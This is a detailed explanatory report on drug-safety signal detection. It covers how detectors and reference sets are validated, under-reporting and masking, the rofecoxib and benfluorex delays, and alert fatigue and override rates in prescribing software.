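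For example, suppose half of all duplicate reports are easy to spot and half are hard. A detector finds 90 per cent of the easy ones and 30 per cent of the hard ones, so its true recall is 60 per cent. If the researchers' search turns up nine easy duplicates for every hard one, the measured recall will be 84 per cent.

The choice of positives matters in practice too. Recall for VigiBase's newer duplicate detector varied widely across the lists of duplicates used to test it. Those lists included only duplicates that somebody had already found, so recall could be even lower for duplicates that nobody has found.

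It is better to measure precision and recall on separate samples. For precision, researchers can run the software on a random sample of real data and check everything it flags. This sample can't be used to measure recall, because nobody checks what the software didn't flag. The results also apply to only one version of the software, so a new version needs at least some new checking.

### A European list of harms with dates

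Backdating requires a reference set that gives a date for each harm. *Development of a European Union Time-Indexed Reference Dataset* (Kefala, Painter and colleagues, 2026) describes a large one released in March 2026. The set covers centrally authorised medicines, which the European Commission approves for the whole EU, and draws on the Commission's archive of current and past product information.

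The team's software downloaded 17,763 versions of the product information for 1,513 products, going back to 1995, and extracted the section on undesirable effects. The language model DeepSeek-V3 then listed the adverse events in each version. The software used the exact MedDRA term for an event if there was one; otherwise, the model predicted which organ systems the event might belong to and picked the closest term from those groups. Each medicine-event pair was given the date when the event was added to the product information.

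The finished set has 110,823 pairs for 1,479 products that are still authorised. Of these, 82,534 (74.5 per cent) were in the product information from the start, and 28,289 (25.5 per cent) were added after approval. Only the later additions are suitable for testing early detection, because regulators knew about the others before the products went on sale.

Two researchers checked the model's output against the latest document for each product and found it 95.1 per cent accurate. Missing events were the most common error, and the team added them by hand. This check was more thorough than most large reference sets get, but it covered only the latest versions, while the dates depend on the older ones. If the model missed an event in the first version and found it in the second, a side effect known from the trials could appear to have been discovered after approval.

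The coding is weaker than the extraction. The software found a MedDRA term for 95.7 per cent of events, 73.5 per cent by exact match and 22.2 per cent with the model's help. These figures don't measure how often the term was right, and Kefala and colleagues warn that some near matches may be imprecise. In a test, a wrong term could make a correct alert look like a false alarm.

The organ systems are even less reliable. Many MedDRA terms belong to more than one organ system, one of which is designated as primary. The team's program kept whichever it had loaded last, which was usually a secondary one. An analysis of skin reactions, for example, could therefore miss some of them and include other kinds of reactions.

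The dates also come somewhat late, because they record when the product information changed, which can be several months after someone first noticed the signal. Reports prompted by the investigation can arrive in between and make a method look faster than it was. For the 264 European signals in *Zoo or Savannah?*, researchers had recorded when the agency's signal team first discussed each one. That date is a better cut-off but is available for far fewer pairs.

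Kefala and colleagues compare their set with eight earlier ones. Some, like OMOP's, are small collections of harmful and harmless pairs that experts put together. Others, like SIDER and PVLens, are large collections of reactions that software extracted from product labels:

| Reference set | Harmful pairs | Harmless pairs | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMOP, 2013 | 165 | 234 | Four outcomes |
| GRiP, 2015 | 37 | 90 | 16 medicines, in children |
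| Japanese set, 2024 | 127 | 386 | 43 medicines, 15 events |
| SIDER 4.1, 2015 | About 140,000 | None | Product labels, not updated since |
| PVLens, 2025 | About 610,000 | None | American labels |
| New European set, 2026 | 110,823 | None | EU-wide authorisations |

The new set's advantage is that it combines size, dates and standard codes. It is not the first dated list, though. CIOMS cites one that Harpaz and colleagues published in 2014, which the comparison omits.

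Product labels list a medicine's known reactions but not the events it doesn't cause, so researchers need another way to choose harmless pairs of medicine and event. Norén and colleagues used pairs in which neither the event nor any closely related one appeared in the product information. Some of those pairs may be real harms that nobody has recognised yet, and the test would count detecting one as an error.

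A reference set based on label changes is only partly independent of the report databases, although Kefala and colleagues argue that theirs is independent, which would prevent circular testing. Many label changes begin with case reports, and most of the European agency's potential signals come from screening EudraVigilance. Such a set therefore favours methods that resemble current screening, and it can't show whether a new method would find the harms that current screening misses.

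### A checklist, applied to software that removes names

*Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition* (Norén, Meldau and Ellenius, 2025) offers a checklist for organisations that build or buy software to find rare events. The checklist covers how the problem is defined, how test cases are chosen, whether the statistics account for the base rate, how the software performs on different kinds of data, and how it fits into people's work. The paper also recommends "structured case-level examination", in which reviewers study individual successes and errors as well as the totals.

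One of the paper's case studies is a language model that removes people's names from case reports. It labels each word as a name or not a name. The developers trained it on public data and on reports from Yellow Card, the British reporting scheme. The detailed figures here are second-hand, from *Critical Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence for Rare-Event Recognition*, a summary of the paper by the AI vendor OwnYourAI.

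The checklist starts with what the software is for and what harm its errors could do. Recall matters more than precision because a missed name can expose a patient, while wrongly removing a word usually does little damage, though deleting "Parkinson" from "Parkinson's disease" could hide a diagnosis. The test cases should include names that are hard to recognise, such as initials and misspellings, since a test made up of full names after "Mr" would exaggerate recall.

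The model's specificity was 99.95 per cent, but its precision was only 55 per cent because names are so rare in the text. In a million words, it would wrongly remove about 500 and correctly remove about 610. That is probably acceptable, since losing 500 words in a million will seldom change the meaning of a report. But if each mistake took up an hour of a reviewer's time, as it might in signal detection, 500 of them would be a serious burden.

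A recall figure doesn't show which names the model missed, so the same figure could come from elementary mistakes or from hard cases. CIOMS gives an example of each. Leaving in a full name after "Mr" would be an elementary mistake, and users might reasonably stop trusting the software. But if the model left in "AF", even an expert might not know whether it meant a patient's initials or atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat.

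Another of the paper's case studies, a set of rules for finding reports about pregnancy, shows how performance can vary with the kind of data. According to OwnYourAI, the rules' recall was 75 per cent overall but 91 per cent for reports in E2B, the international electronic format, so recall on the remaining reports must have been below 75 per cent. An organisation that still receives many reports in older formats should expect to miss more pregnancies than the overall figure suggests.

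The third case study is VigiBase's duplicate detector, which did poorly in an early precision test because its training examples included too few non-duplicates. A test set with the same imbalance might not have revealed the problem.

### Why few studies test people and software together

The last item on the checklist, how software fits into people's work, has the least evidence behind it. Most tools prepare material for a person, so the combined score of tool and person is what matters. In Drug Safety Matters' *How to use artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance, part 1*, Norén recalls duplicate detection that highlighted nearly every real duplicate but also huge numbers of false ones. The reviewers became numb and missed real duplicates. If software flags 98 per cent of duplicates and reviewers recognise 60 per cent of the ones it flags, together they find only 59 per cent of all duplicates.

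CIOMS notes that the field has little experience of testing teams of people and software, partly because people can't forget what they know. Researchers can limit a database to what was known in 2010, but experienced assessors will already have heard of Pandemrix and narcolepsy. People also differ in skill, so a study needs many reviewers to separate the effect of the software from differences between its users. And if the team is meant to do better than experts working alone, the experts' verdicts can't be used as the correct answers.

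The GPT-4o study of skin reactions avoided most of these problems because its reviewers were looking for a known reaction and a dermatologist could provide the correct answers. Signal detection is harder to test this way because reviewers must judge new drug-reaction pairs, and nobody knows whether the drug in each pair causes the reaction.

Such a trial would also have to be large. Suppose 1.5 per cent of initial assessments normally lead to a signal and a new tool doubles that to 3 per cent. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 1,500 assessments with the tool and 1,500 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Uppsala's live test of vigiRank included 194 assessments with the new method. Norén points out that generative AI has made tools much cheaper to build but no cheaper to test, so validation is now a larger share of the cost and more tempting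 to skip.

Norén advises anyone considering a tool to pilot it on their own data, because results from an altered test set will not carry over to real use. A pilot can show within weeks how many flags staff receive, how long the flags take to check and how many seem worth pursuing. It can't measure recall unless someone also reads a sample of what the software left unflagged, and at a base rate of 0.1 per cent that sample would have to be very large.

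## Where missed signals are lost

A monitoring system can miss a harm because nobody reports it, screening does not flag the reports, or people see a warning and do not act on it. Better algorithms can help most when screening fails. They would have helped less with rofecoxib and benfluorex, two of the best-known failures, because people had good reasons for concern years before those medicines left the market.

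### Harms that nobody reports

To measure under-reporting, researchers search intensively for adverse drug reactions in a group of patients and then check how many reached an official reporting system. In *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94 per cent of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82 to 98 per cent. The median under-reporting rate was only a little lower, at 85 per cent, in 19 studies of a particular serious reaction to a particular medicine.

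This range is too wide for anyone to estimate the number of cases from the number of reports. Twenty reports would mean about 110 cases if doctors reported 18 per cent of them, but 1,000 if they reported 2 per cent.

*Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites reporting rates for some of the most severe reactions. Canada's national programme received reports of only 4 per cent of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which large areas of skin detach. The Australian rates are higher. Staff at one centre filed reports for 71.6 per cent of 81 patients with severe skin reactions, and the rate was 47.5 per cent for a separate group of 80 patients with anaphylaxis. Doctors can hardly overlook these reactions, so many must recognise one and still not report it. An earlier review, which García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023) updated in *Factors Associated with Underreporting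 of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, found that under-reporting was strongly related to health professionals' knowledge and attitudes.

Under-reporting slows statistical screening but does not always stop it from finding a signal. If doctors report 6 per cent of adverse events, whatever the drug or event, each event's share of the reports stays the same, and so does the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). But a common minimum for an alert is three reports, which take an average of 50 cases to collect at that rate and 150 at 2 per cent. The PRR becomes misleading when doctors readily report heart attacks for medicines they already suspect but seldom for one they don't.

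Heart attacks caused by a medicine are especially easy to miss because heart attacks are common anyway. Suppose a doctor has 100 elderly patients on an arthritis medicine, two of whom would have a heart attack this year without it. If the medicine doubles the risk, the doctor sees four heart attacks, all in people with other plausible causes. Among a million such patients, the medicine would cause 20,000 extra heart attacks, yet no single doctor would have much reason to suspect it. *The Tell-Tale Heart* makes the same point about hip fractures in people taking proton pump inhibitors. Insurance claims, health records or a trial with a comparison group are better places to look for such harms.

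### How publicity changes reporting

Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, found 2,422 VigiBase reports of heart attacks in people taking rofecoxib, an anti-inflammatory painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx and withdrew in September 2004. In 93 per cent of them, the heart attack happened before the withdrawal but was reported only after the risk had become public. The lower limit of the EBGM crossed the alert threshold of 2 in the last quarter of 2004, too late to warn of the risk, and reached 48 in 2006.

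Patadia and colleagues suspect that lawyers encouraged some of these reports, though they did not test this. The evidence is firmer for the HIV medicine tenofovir disoproxil. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that lawyers had submitted 84.5 per cent of the FAERS reports linking it to bone death outside the jaw. The drug's ROR for this harm was 158 in all reports but 6.3 in those from health professionals. The Canadian and Japanese databases gave 6.2 and 10.5, so litigation seems to have exaggerated an existing association, inflating the American figure about 25-fold.

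Publicity can also make reporting more complete. FactCheck.org's *Increase in COVID-19 VAERS Reports Due To Reporting Requirements, Intense Scrutiny* attributes record numbers of vaccine reports to intense public attention and wider legal duties to report. More complete reporting helps assessors find rare reactions, but it makes comparisons with older products misleading.

### Reports that screening fails to flag

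COVID-19 vaccines accounted for 49 per cent of the reports that VigiBase received in 2021. Montes-Grajales, Garcia-Serna and Mestres (2023), in *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on the spontaneous reporting and signal detection*, measured how much these reports masked alerts for other medicines. For each event, they counted the medicines that passed the usual PRR thresholds, first with all reports and then without those that named only COVID-19 vaccines.

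VigiBase lost an average of 40 per cent of its alerts for the 25 events whose reporting rose most. Across the three databases in the study, 280 medicines had an alert for myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, without the vaccine reports, and 190 did with them. FAERS lost no alerts for the 25 events, because American vaccine reports go to VAERS. The study found no overall loss across all 919 events. Masking was therefore severe for events often reported after vaccination but unimportant for most others. Leaving out the vaccine-only reports recovers the missing alerts, but nobody knows how many of them reflected real harms.

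Vaccines can mask each other's signals even in a separate vaccine database. By October 2021, almost half the reports in VAERS named a COVID-19 vaccine, and 92 per cent of those named Pfizer's or Moderna's. An event common to both vaccines could therefore look unremarkable for either. *Signaling COVID‑19 Vaccine Adverse Events* (Harpaz, DuMouchel and colleagues, 2022) found that standard scores could miss or delay alerts for seven events, including myocarditis and Bell's palsy, a facial weakness. A regression method that adjusts for other products partly solved the problem. The researchers chose those seven events because they showed strong masking, and found that masking was rare across all possible vaccine-event pairs. Most of the researchers worked for Oracle, which sells screening software.

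One co-author, Ana Szarfman of the FDA, is now central to a political dispute. *PSI Chairman Johnson Releases Report* (2026), from the office of Sen. Ron Johnson, presents allegations by the Republican majority staff of a Senate subcommittee. The staff say that Szarfman told senior FDA officials about masking in 2021, and that the officials kept the older method and eventually told Szarfman to stop producing analyses. One of these analyses reportedly contained about 25 alerts that the agency's method had missed, including alerts for sudden cardiac death and Bell's palsy.

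Harpaz and colleagues found the same weakness, which supports the technical complaint. But an alert does not show that a vaccine caused an event, and FDA and CDC already had Bell's palsy on their list of events to watch. According to IBTimes UK's *Fact Check*, the Senate report concerns detection methods and does not establish the 3.9 million deaths that Johnson later claimed on television.

Coding can hide a pattern too. MedDRA has no separate term for avascular necrosis, in which bone dies for lack of blood, often at the hip. Reports of it fall under a general term that also covers cases in the jaw, which have different causes. Qi and colleagues had to remove 9,804 of 33,964 reports, or 29 per cent, because other details pointed to the jaw. They used fixed rules, and software that reads the written narratives might do this better.

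### Rofecoxib: the evidence and the response

The main evidence against rofecoxib came from trials:

| Date | What the data showed | What the company and regulators did |
|---|---|---|
| May 1999 | Trials in more than 5,000 people, mostly lasting under six months, had found less damage to the gut than with older painkillers | Sales began |
| June 2000 | In the VIGOR trial, 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% on naproxen | FDA received the results; the prevailing explanation was that naproxen protects the heart |
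| 2001 | A pooled analysis of 23 trials found no excess of clotting events, but the trials had not set out to look for one | FDA's advisers doubted that VIGOR applied to ordinary patients, since it used twice the highest recommended dose |
| 2002 | Placebo trials in Alzheimer's disease found no excess of clotting events but a non-significant rise in deaths from them | The American product information gained a warning in April; Australian doctors did not receive one |
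| October 2003 | Australia's database held 15 heart attack reports by the end of the year | Australia's advisory committee issued its first alert |
| September 2004 | In the APPROVe trial, patients on rofecoxib had 1.92 times the risk of clotting events of those on placebo | Merck withdrew the medicine worldwide |

VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. But to explain the whole gap between the two groups, naproxen would have had to prevent four-fifths of heart attacks. Aspirin, which affects platelets in a similar way, prevents perhaps a quarter to a third. The trial's 8,076 patients had only about 24 heart attacks, so chance could have widened the gap. Even so, the naproxen explanation was weak from the start, and the obvious next step was a placebo-controlled trial designed to count heart attacks. APPROVe, the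 trial that finally settled the matter, was instead testing whether rofecoxib prevented bowel polyps.

By one estimate, rofecoxib caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of heart disease in the United States.

### Would automated screening have been faster?

Australian researchers later went back through the national database of case reports year by year, looking for signals about rofecoxib and rosiglitazone, a diabetes medicine that can cause heart failure. They screened the reports using the PRR, the ROR and the IC, and also analysed insurance claims from about 250,000 veterans.

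For the claims, they used sequence symmetry analysis. This method takes people who both started rofecoxib and went to hospital with a heart attack, and compares how many had the heart attack after starting the drug with how many had it before. If the drug and heart attacks are unrelated, the two numbers should be about equal, after an adjustment for trends in prescribing and illness. By the end of 2001, the adjusted ratio of after to before was 1.89, with a 99 per cent confidence interval of 1.35 to 2.66.

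| | Rofecoxib and heart attack | Rosiglitazone and heart failure |
|---|---|---|
| First Australian report | May 2001 | November 2000 |
| Alert from case reports | End of 2002, from 6 reports | End of 2000 for the ROR and IC, from 1 report; end of 2003 for the PRR, from 12 |
| Alert from claims | End of 2001 | 2005, from use of a heart failure medicine; 2006, from hospital admissions |
| Official action | US warning in 2002, Australian alert in 2003, withdrawal in 2004 | Stronger US warnings in 2002, US boxed warning in 2007 |

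Claims data produced a signal sooner than case reports for rofecoxib, but much later for rosiglitazone. The rosiglitazone signal was late because Australia did not subsidise the drug until October 2003, so the veterans' claims contained very little of it before then. The early alert about rosiglitazone from case reports was partly luck. It came from a single report of heart failure, which a three-report minimum would have excluded, and no other arrived for the next two years.

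Six spontaneous reports were enough to detect a raised rate of heart attacks from rofecoxib in Australia, so *The new age of pharmacovigilance* overstated its case when it argued that spontaneous reporting cannot detect one. But three of the six reports arrived in 2002, the year of the American warning, and publicity may have prompted them.

Evidence from larger collections of health records is mixed. Patadia and colleagues used European data covering 30 million people and found a relative risk of 4.5 as early as the third quarter of 2000, about four years before VigiBase produced an alert. That lead is probably exaggerated. Their VigiBase search covered three narrow terms, such as "acute myocardial infarction", and apparently left out plain "myocardial infarction". It found no report until late 2003, although Australia had received its first in May 2001. The European analysis also did not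 correct for confounding, and in real use the records would have arrived six months to a year late.

In *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) tested two study designs on British records, looking for heart attacks, strokes and heart failure together. A case–control comparison of current with past users reached statistical significance after rofecoxib had been on the market for three years, with a ratio of 1.46. A case-crossover design, which compares each patient's use of the medicine just before the event with their earlier use, did so after two years, with a ratio of 3.94. The faster result is somewhat suspect because rofecoxib use was rising, so patients were more likely to be taking it in the later period even if it did not cause these events.

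All these researchers knew which harm to look for, but a regulator in 2001 would have been screening thousands of drug-event pairs. In an earlier test, sequence symmetry analysis had a recall of 61 per cent and a specificity of 93 per cent. Among 10,000 pairs with 100 real harms, it would produce 61 correct alerts and 693 false ones. The rofecoxib alert would have been one of about 750 awaiting review.

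VIGOR also came before every one of these alerts, so screening would not have discovered the problem, but it could have helped to interpret VIGOR's result. Screening of claims and health records compared people taking rofecoxib with people not taking it, or with the same people at other times, so a protective effect of naproxen could not explain the alerts. An alert in 2001 would have been a good reason to stop accepting that effect as the explanation for VIGOR.

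Regulators were slow to adopt the approach. As late as 2020, King, Pratt and colleagues wrote in *Detecting Medicine Safety Signals Using Prescription Sequence Symmetry Analysis* that the Australian regulator relied mainly on spontaneous reports, company notifications and information from other agencies.

### Benfluorex: a known danger under another name

Benfluorex, which the French company Servier sold as Mediator, is a chemical relative of the appetite suppressants fenfluramine and dexfenfluramine. The body turns all of them into norfenfluramine, which can damage heart valves. Servier marketed benfluorex for diabetes and raised blood fats, so the connection was easy to overlook. *Drug-Induced- or Rheumatic- Valvular Heart Disease in Patients Exposed to Benfluorex?* gives the main dates:

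| Date | What the data showed | What companies and regulators did |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Doctors had linked the appetite suppressants to valve disease and high blood pressure in the lungs | The appetite suppressants left the market, but benfluorex stayed |
| 2004–05 | Clinical evidence against benfluorex had appeared | Sales ended in Italy and then Spain |
| 2006–09 | A French hospital was admitting patients with unexplained leaking valves | Sales continued in France, Portugal and Cyprus |
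| December 2009 | Evidence of valve damage had accumulated | The European Medicines Agency recommended withdrawal throughout the EU |

The hospital study, *Benfluorex and Unexplained Valvular Heart Disease*, reviewed admissions from January 2003 to June 2009 and found 27 people whose leaking mitral valve had no known cause. Nineteen of them had taken benfluorex, compared with three of 54 similar patients whose valve disease had an explanation. The adjusted odds ratio was 17.1, with a confidence interval from 3.5 to 83, so even with so few patients there was little doubt that the effect existed, though its size was uncertain. In a randomised trial, *Echocardiographic Evidence for Valvular Toxicity of Benfluorex*, new or worse valve leaks appeared in 82 patients on benfluorex and 33 on another diabetes medicine. Most of the leaks were mild and none caused symptoms.

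Screening software normally treats benfluorex and fenfluramine as unrelated names. A program that grouped medicines by their breakdown products could have moved benfluorex to the top of a review list in 1997, and so could a chemist with a list of products on sale. The missing step was a decision to apply what people already knew about fenfluramine to benfluorex.

Companies can also block the flow of information. *Why are there deadly drugs?* describes documented cases in which companies disguised the nature of reactions they reported to regulators, and discusses dexfenfluramine in this context. In 2021 a Paris court convicted Servier of aggravated deception and involuntary manslaughter over Mediator, and fined the French medicines agency for acting too late.

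### Why the clotting alert worked

Authorities acted much faster when some people developed blood clots after receiving the AstraZeneca or Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine. In early 2021, European doctors began reporting clots in unusual places, such as the veins that drain the brain, in recently vaccinated people with low platelet counts. On 7 April, about ten weeks after the EU authorised AstraZeneca's vaccine, the European Medicines Agency concluded that the vaccine's product information should list these clots as a very rare side effect. Six days later, American agencies recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six cases among more than 6.8 million doses.

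Six heart attacks among that many people would not have stood out. But platelets help blood to clot, so clots in someone with very few platelets are strange enough for a doctor to investigate a single case. The illness usually began within three weeks of vaccination, soon enough for the injection to be an obvious possible cause. Doctors were also watching for reactions, and American doctors knew from the European reports what to look for.

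Authorities also knew roughly how many doses people had received, so they could compare the cases with the number they would normally expect. Laboratory researchers soon found an antibody that activates platelets, which explained how the vaccine could cause the clots. The United States could also pause one vaccine more easily because it had two others.

Algorithms contributed little to this success. Standard screening checks one event at a time, whereas clinicians noticed a combination of two. The response still came too late for some people. According to Voices for Vaccines (2025), CDC experts linked nine American deaths to the clotting condition after Johnson & Johnson's vaccine.

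### How much delay algorithms can remove

Serious reactions often take years to identify. Between 1975 and 1999, 81 products in the main American prescribing guide received boxed warnings about newly discovered serious harms, and only half of those harms emerged within seven years of launch.

Screening can work much faster when doctors already know what to report. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* examined rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle, in people taking the cholesterol medicine rosuvastatin. The PRR and ROR produced an alert 5 to 7 months after the drug's American launch, and the IC took 8 to 10 months. The product information had warned of rhabdomyolysis from launch, so this is close to a best case. The European Medicines Agency's evaluation, in which screening found about half of the important cases first, is a better guide to routine use.

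An earlier alert saves patients only if somebody acts on it. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* measured the time from the first reported reaction to the first withdrawal anywhere in the world. The median was six years overall and three years for medicines launched after 1960. When the first report came sooner after launch, the time from report to withdrawal was no shorter. The figures exclude harmful medicines that nobody withdrew. They may also understate the delay for recent launches, since a medicine launched five years ago cannot yet have had a 15-year delay.

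Much of that interval cannot be shortened by screening software. A first report is rarely enough to justify a withdrawal, and regulators need time to gather better evidence. Software can speed up that work by searching health records as soon as a suspicion arises, provided the records cover the medicine and contain the event. It can also correct masking, separate conditions that share a code and flag medicines closely related to one already banned. But with rofecoxib and benfluorex, the longest delays came after someone had seen the danger. To shorten them, a regulator would have had to demand a decisive trial or restrict sales before the evidence was complete.

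## False alarms and alert fatigue

Lowering a threshold catches more harms but also produces more alerts, and when harms are rare, most of those alerts will be false. Alert fatigue is the decline in attention among people who receive many irrelevant alerts. It could affect the assessors who review potential signals and the doctors whose prescribing software warns them about risky orders. The evidence about doctors is much better, because hospital computers log every warning and what the doctor did next.

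### How few potential signals reach the committee

In 2025, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) reviewed 1,201 signals and sent 33 to its expert committee, or one for every 31 reviews, excluding those still open at the end of the year. The proportion was similar in 2024 (39 of 1,254), although the number of reviews has fallen from 1,888 in 2020. The committee received 60 signals from all sources in 2025. EMA calls these "confirmed", which means only that the committee member or country responsible for the medicine agreed that the signal deserved assessment, not that the medicine caused the event.

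Adding more screeners produced few confirmed signals. In a pilot that began in February 2018, companies also monitored the European database for selected medicines. By the end of 2025 they had sent regulators 61 separate signal notifications. Regulators considered 13 of them valid and confirmed one. The EU has now ended the pilot.

The 1,201 potential signals had already passed an initial screening. *Screening for adverse reactions in EudraVigilance* (Candore, 2016) compared the agency's old screening rules with new ones. The old rules highlighted 134,396 medicine-event pairs and led to three validated signals, or about one for every 45,000 pairs. The new rules highlighted 74,707 pairs and led to seven, or about one for every 11,000. These counts are too small to prove that the new rules find more signals, but the new rules clearly reduced the number of pairs to review. For most pairs, an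 assessor looks only at a line of summary figures and decides whether to open the reports.

### What each filter discards

A minimum number of reports is the simplest filter. EMA requires three for medicines under additional monitoring, many of them new, and five for the rest. Candore tested this rule and others against reactions listed in product information:

| What triggers a flag | Recall | Precision |
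|---|---|---|
| High ROR, at least 3 reports | 40.6% | 11.0% |
| High ROR, at least 5 reports | 35.6% | 15.3% |
| An event on a short list of "designated" events | 19.1% | 15.4% |
| A death involving an important medical event | 40.9% | 5.4% |

Of 1,000 known reactions, the three-report rule would detect 406 and raise about 3,300 false alarms. The five-report rule would detect 356 and raise about 2,000, giving about 1,300 fewer false alarms but missing 50 more real reactions. Many of those 50 would probably be detected later, since more reports may arrive. But if 6 per cent of cases are reported, an average of 83 cases would have occurred by the fifth report, compared with 50 by the third.

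Requiring a higher reporting ratio is a worse way to reduce false alarms. Candore found that it loses many real reactions and removes few false ones. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) explains that reporting ratios tend to be higher for medicines that raise the risk more, so a higher cut-off can hide a reaction whose risk is only modestly raised. This matters most when the illness is common, as with rofecoxib.

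Another filter keeps only serious events. EMA's list of important medical events has nearly 8,000 terms, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. If applied strictly, this filter would discard reactions that are milder but still unpleasant. The signals the committee assessed in 2025 included nightmares with galantamine, a dementia medicine, and eyelash growth with the cancer medicine afatinib, which led to a change in the product information.

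To limit such losses, EMA also has a list of 62 designated medical events, such as liver failure, that are often caused by medicines. Assessors look at reports of these events whatever the statistics show. Among pairs that the five-report rule did not flag, one in seven involving a listed event was a known reaction, compared with one in 42 for deaths. However, the list leaves out conditions that are common in the general population, according to EMA's *Signal management* page. Individual doctors are also least likely to suspect that a medicine caused these conditions.

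Assessors can also set aside reactions that the product information already covers. This saves a lot of work, but a known reaction can turn out to be more frequent or more severe than anyone thought. In 2025 the committee assessed a new aspect of clozapine's known effect on white blood cells, which led to new product information and a letter to health professionals. A filter that removed every known reaction would have prevented both.

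These figures measure workload, so they can't show whether an assessor who has closed 30 false leads reads the next one less carefully. Norén's account of reviewers who grew numb to false duplicates suggests that this can happen.

### How often doctors override warnings

When a doctor orders a medicine on a hospital computer, software checks the order against the patient's record. If the patient already takes a drug that interacts with the new one, a warning appears, and the doctor can cancel the order, change it, or continue, which is called an override.

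Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46 and 96 per cent of alerts. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, put the average override rate for drug interaction alerts at 79.8 per cent. The true rate may be higher, because some doctors cancel an order after an alert and then enter it again. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* counted re-entering an identical order within 48 hours as an override because this happened often.

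Many overrides are good decisions. A doctor may know that the patient has taken both medicines for years without trouble, or may plan extra blood tests. Researchers therefore have pharmacists or doctors read the patient's record and judge whether each override was appropriate. Poly and colleagues include an American outpatient study by Nanji and colleagues that did this for several types of alert. The last column combines the two rates:

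| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate medicine | 29% | 82% | 5 |
| Allergy | 77% | 92% | 6 |
| Cheaper or preferred product | 85% | 57% | 37 |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% | 48 |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% | 53 |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69 |

Doctors overrode allergy and kidney alerts about equally often, but they were usually right to override the allergy alerts and usually wrong to override the kidney alerts. A hospital that tracked only override rates would miss this difference.

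Judgements of whether an override is appropriate vary widely between studies. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined interaction alerts in American primary care over the same three years as Nanji's study. It found 68 per cent of overrides appropriate, compared with Nanji's 12 per cent, even though it sampled the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often and might have been expected to do worse. Reviewers within each study agreed closely, with kappas of 0.84 and 0.89, so the gap probably comes from different criteria or different alerts. O'Sullivan and colleagues found an even wider range across studies, from 3 per cent of overrides judged inappropriate to more than 90 per cent.

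Even on the more generous estimate, some inappropriate overrides put patients at risk of serious harm. Of the 158 overrides judged inappropriate in the primary care study, 45 risked a sharp fall in blood pressure, 34 risked serotonin syndrome (a potentially fatal drug reaction), and 26 risked damage to the heart.

### Tired doctors or bad alerts?

Doctors might ignore an alert because they are worn down by all the others, or because that particular alert isn't worth heeding. The first problem calls for fewer interruptions, but a useless alert needs to be fixed or switched off even if it is the only one all day.

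Chart reviews help to identify bad alerts, since a high share of appropriate overrides means that doctors often had good reason to continue. They are less helpful for identifying fatigue, because a doctor can also wrongly override an alert after misunderstanding its wording, lacking relevant knowledge or disagreeing with the rule. The reasons doctors give don't settle the matter either, because one of the most common, "will monitor", is also the quickest to click.

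A better test is whether clinicians respond differently to similar alerts when they receive more of them. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. Clinicians became 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a visit, and acceptance also fell as the share of repeated reminders rose. But they did not become less responsive to a newly introduced alert over the following months, and a heavier workload alone had no clear effect.

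This looks like fatigue, though not from simple overwork. It also shows how hard it is to tell fatigue from good judgment, because doctors are usually right to ignore a warning they have already considered for the same patient. Patients who trigger many reminders are probably also more complicated, and a doctor may sensibly put some of the reminders off.

Removing poor alerts and seeing whether the rest work better gives stronger evidence. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Bakker and colleagues in which intensive care units kept only the drug interaction alerts relevant to intensive care. High-risk drug combinations fell by 12 per cent. If the remaining alerts were unchanged, the most likely explanation is that doctors paid more attention to them once the irrelevant ones were gone.

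Both explanations are therefore partly right, and which one matters more depends on the type of alert. Clinicians in Nanji's study were mostly right to override allergy alerts, but not kidney alerts. How much harm either problem causes is less clear. Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed measured clinical outcomes. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* found just eight controlled studies of interaction alerts between 1990 and 2024, and describes their effect on patients as unproven. *Making Healthcare Safer IV* found moderately strong evidence that medication software in general reduces errors, but weaker evidence that it prevents harm.

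### Flagging only unusual prescriptions

Conventional software catches only the errors someone has written a rule for. MedAware, a commercial system from Israel, instead learns from past records which medicines and doses are usual for which patients. It raises an alert when an order is very unlikely for that patient, such as a diabetes medicine for someone with no sign of diabetes.

*Better medicine through machine learning* describes an early evaluation by Gordon Schiff and colleagues. About three-quarters of the alerts were valid according to patients' charts, and three-quarters of those were clinically useful, so about 56 per cent of all alerts were useful. *Using a Machine Learning System to Identify and Prevent Medication Prescribing Errors* (2020) describes a later test of MedAware on five years of outpatient records from two American medical centres. It produced 10,668 alerts, 68 per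 cent of which the existing software would not have raised. Reviewers judged 80 per cent of a sample of 300 alerts to be clinically valid.

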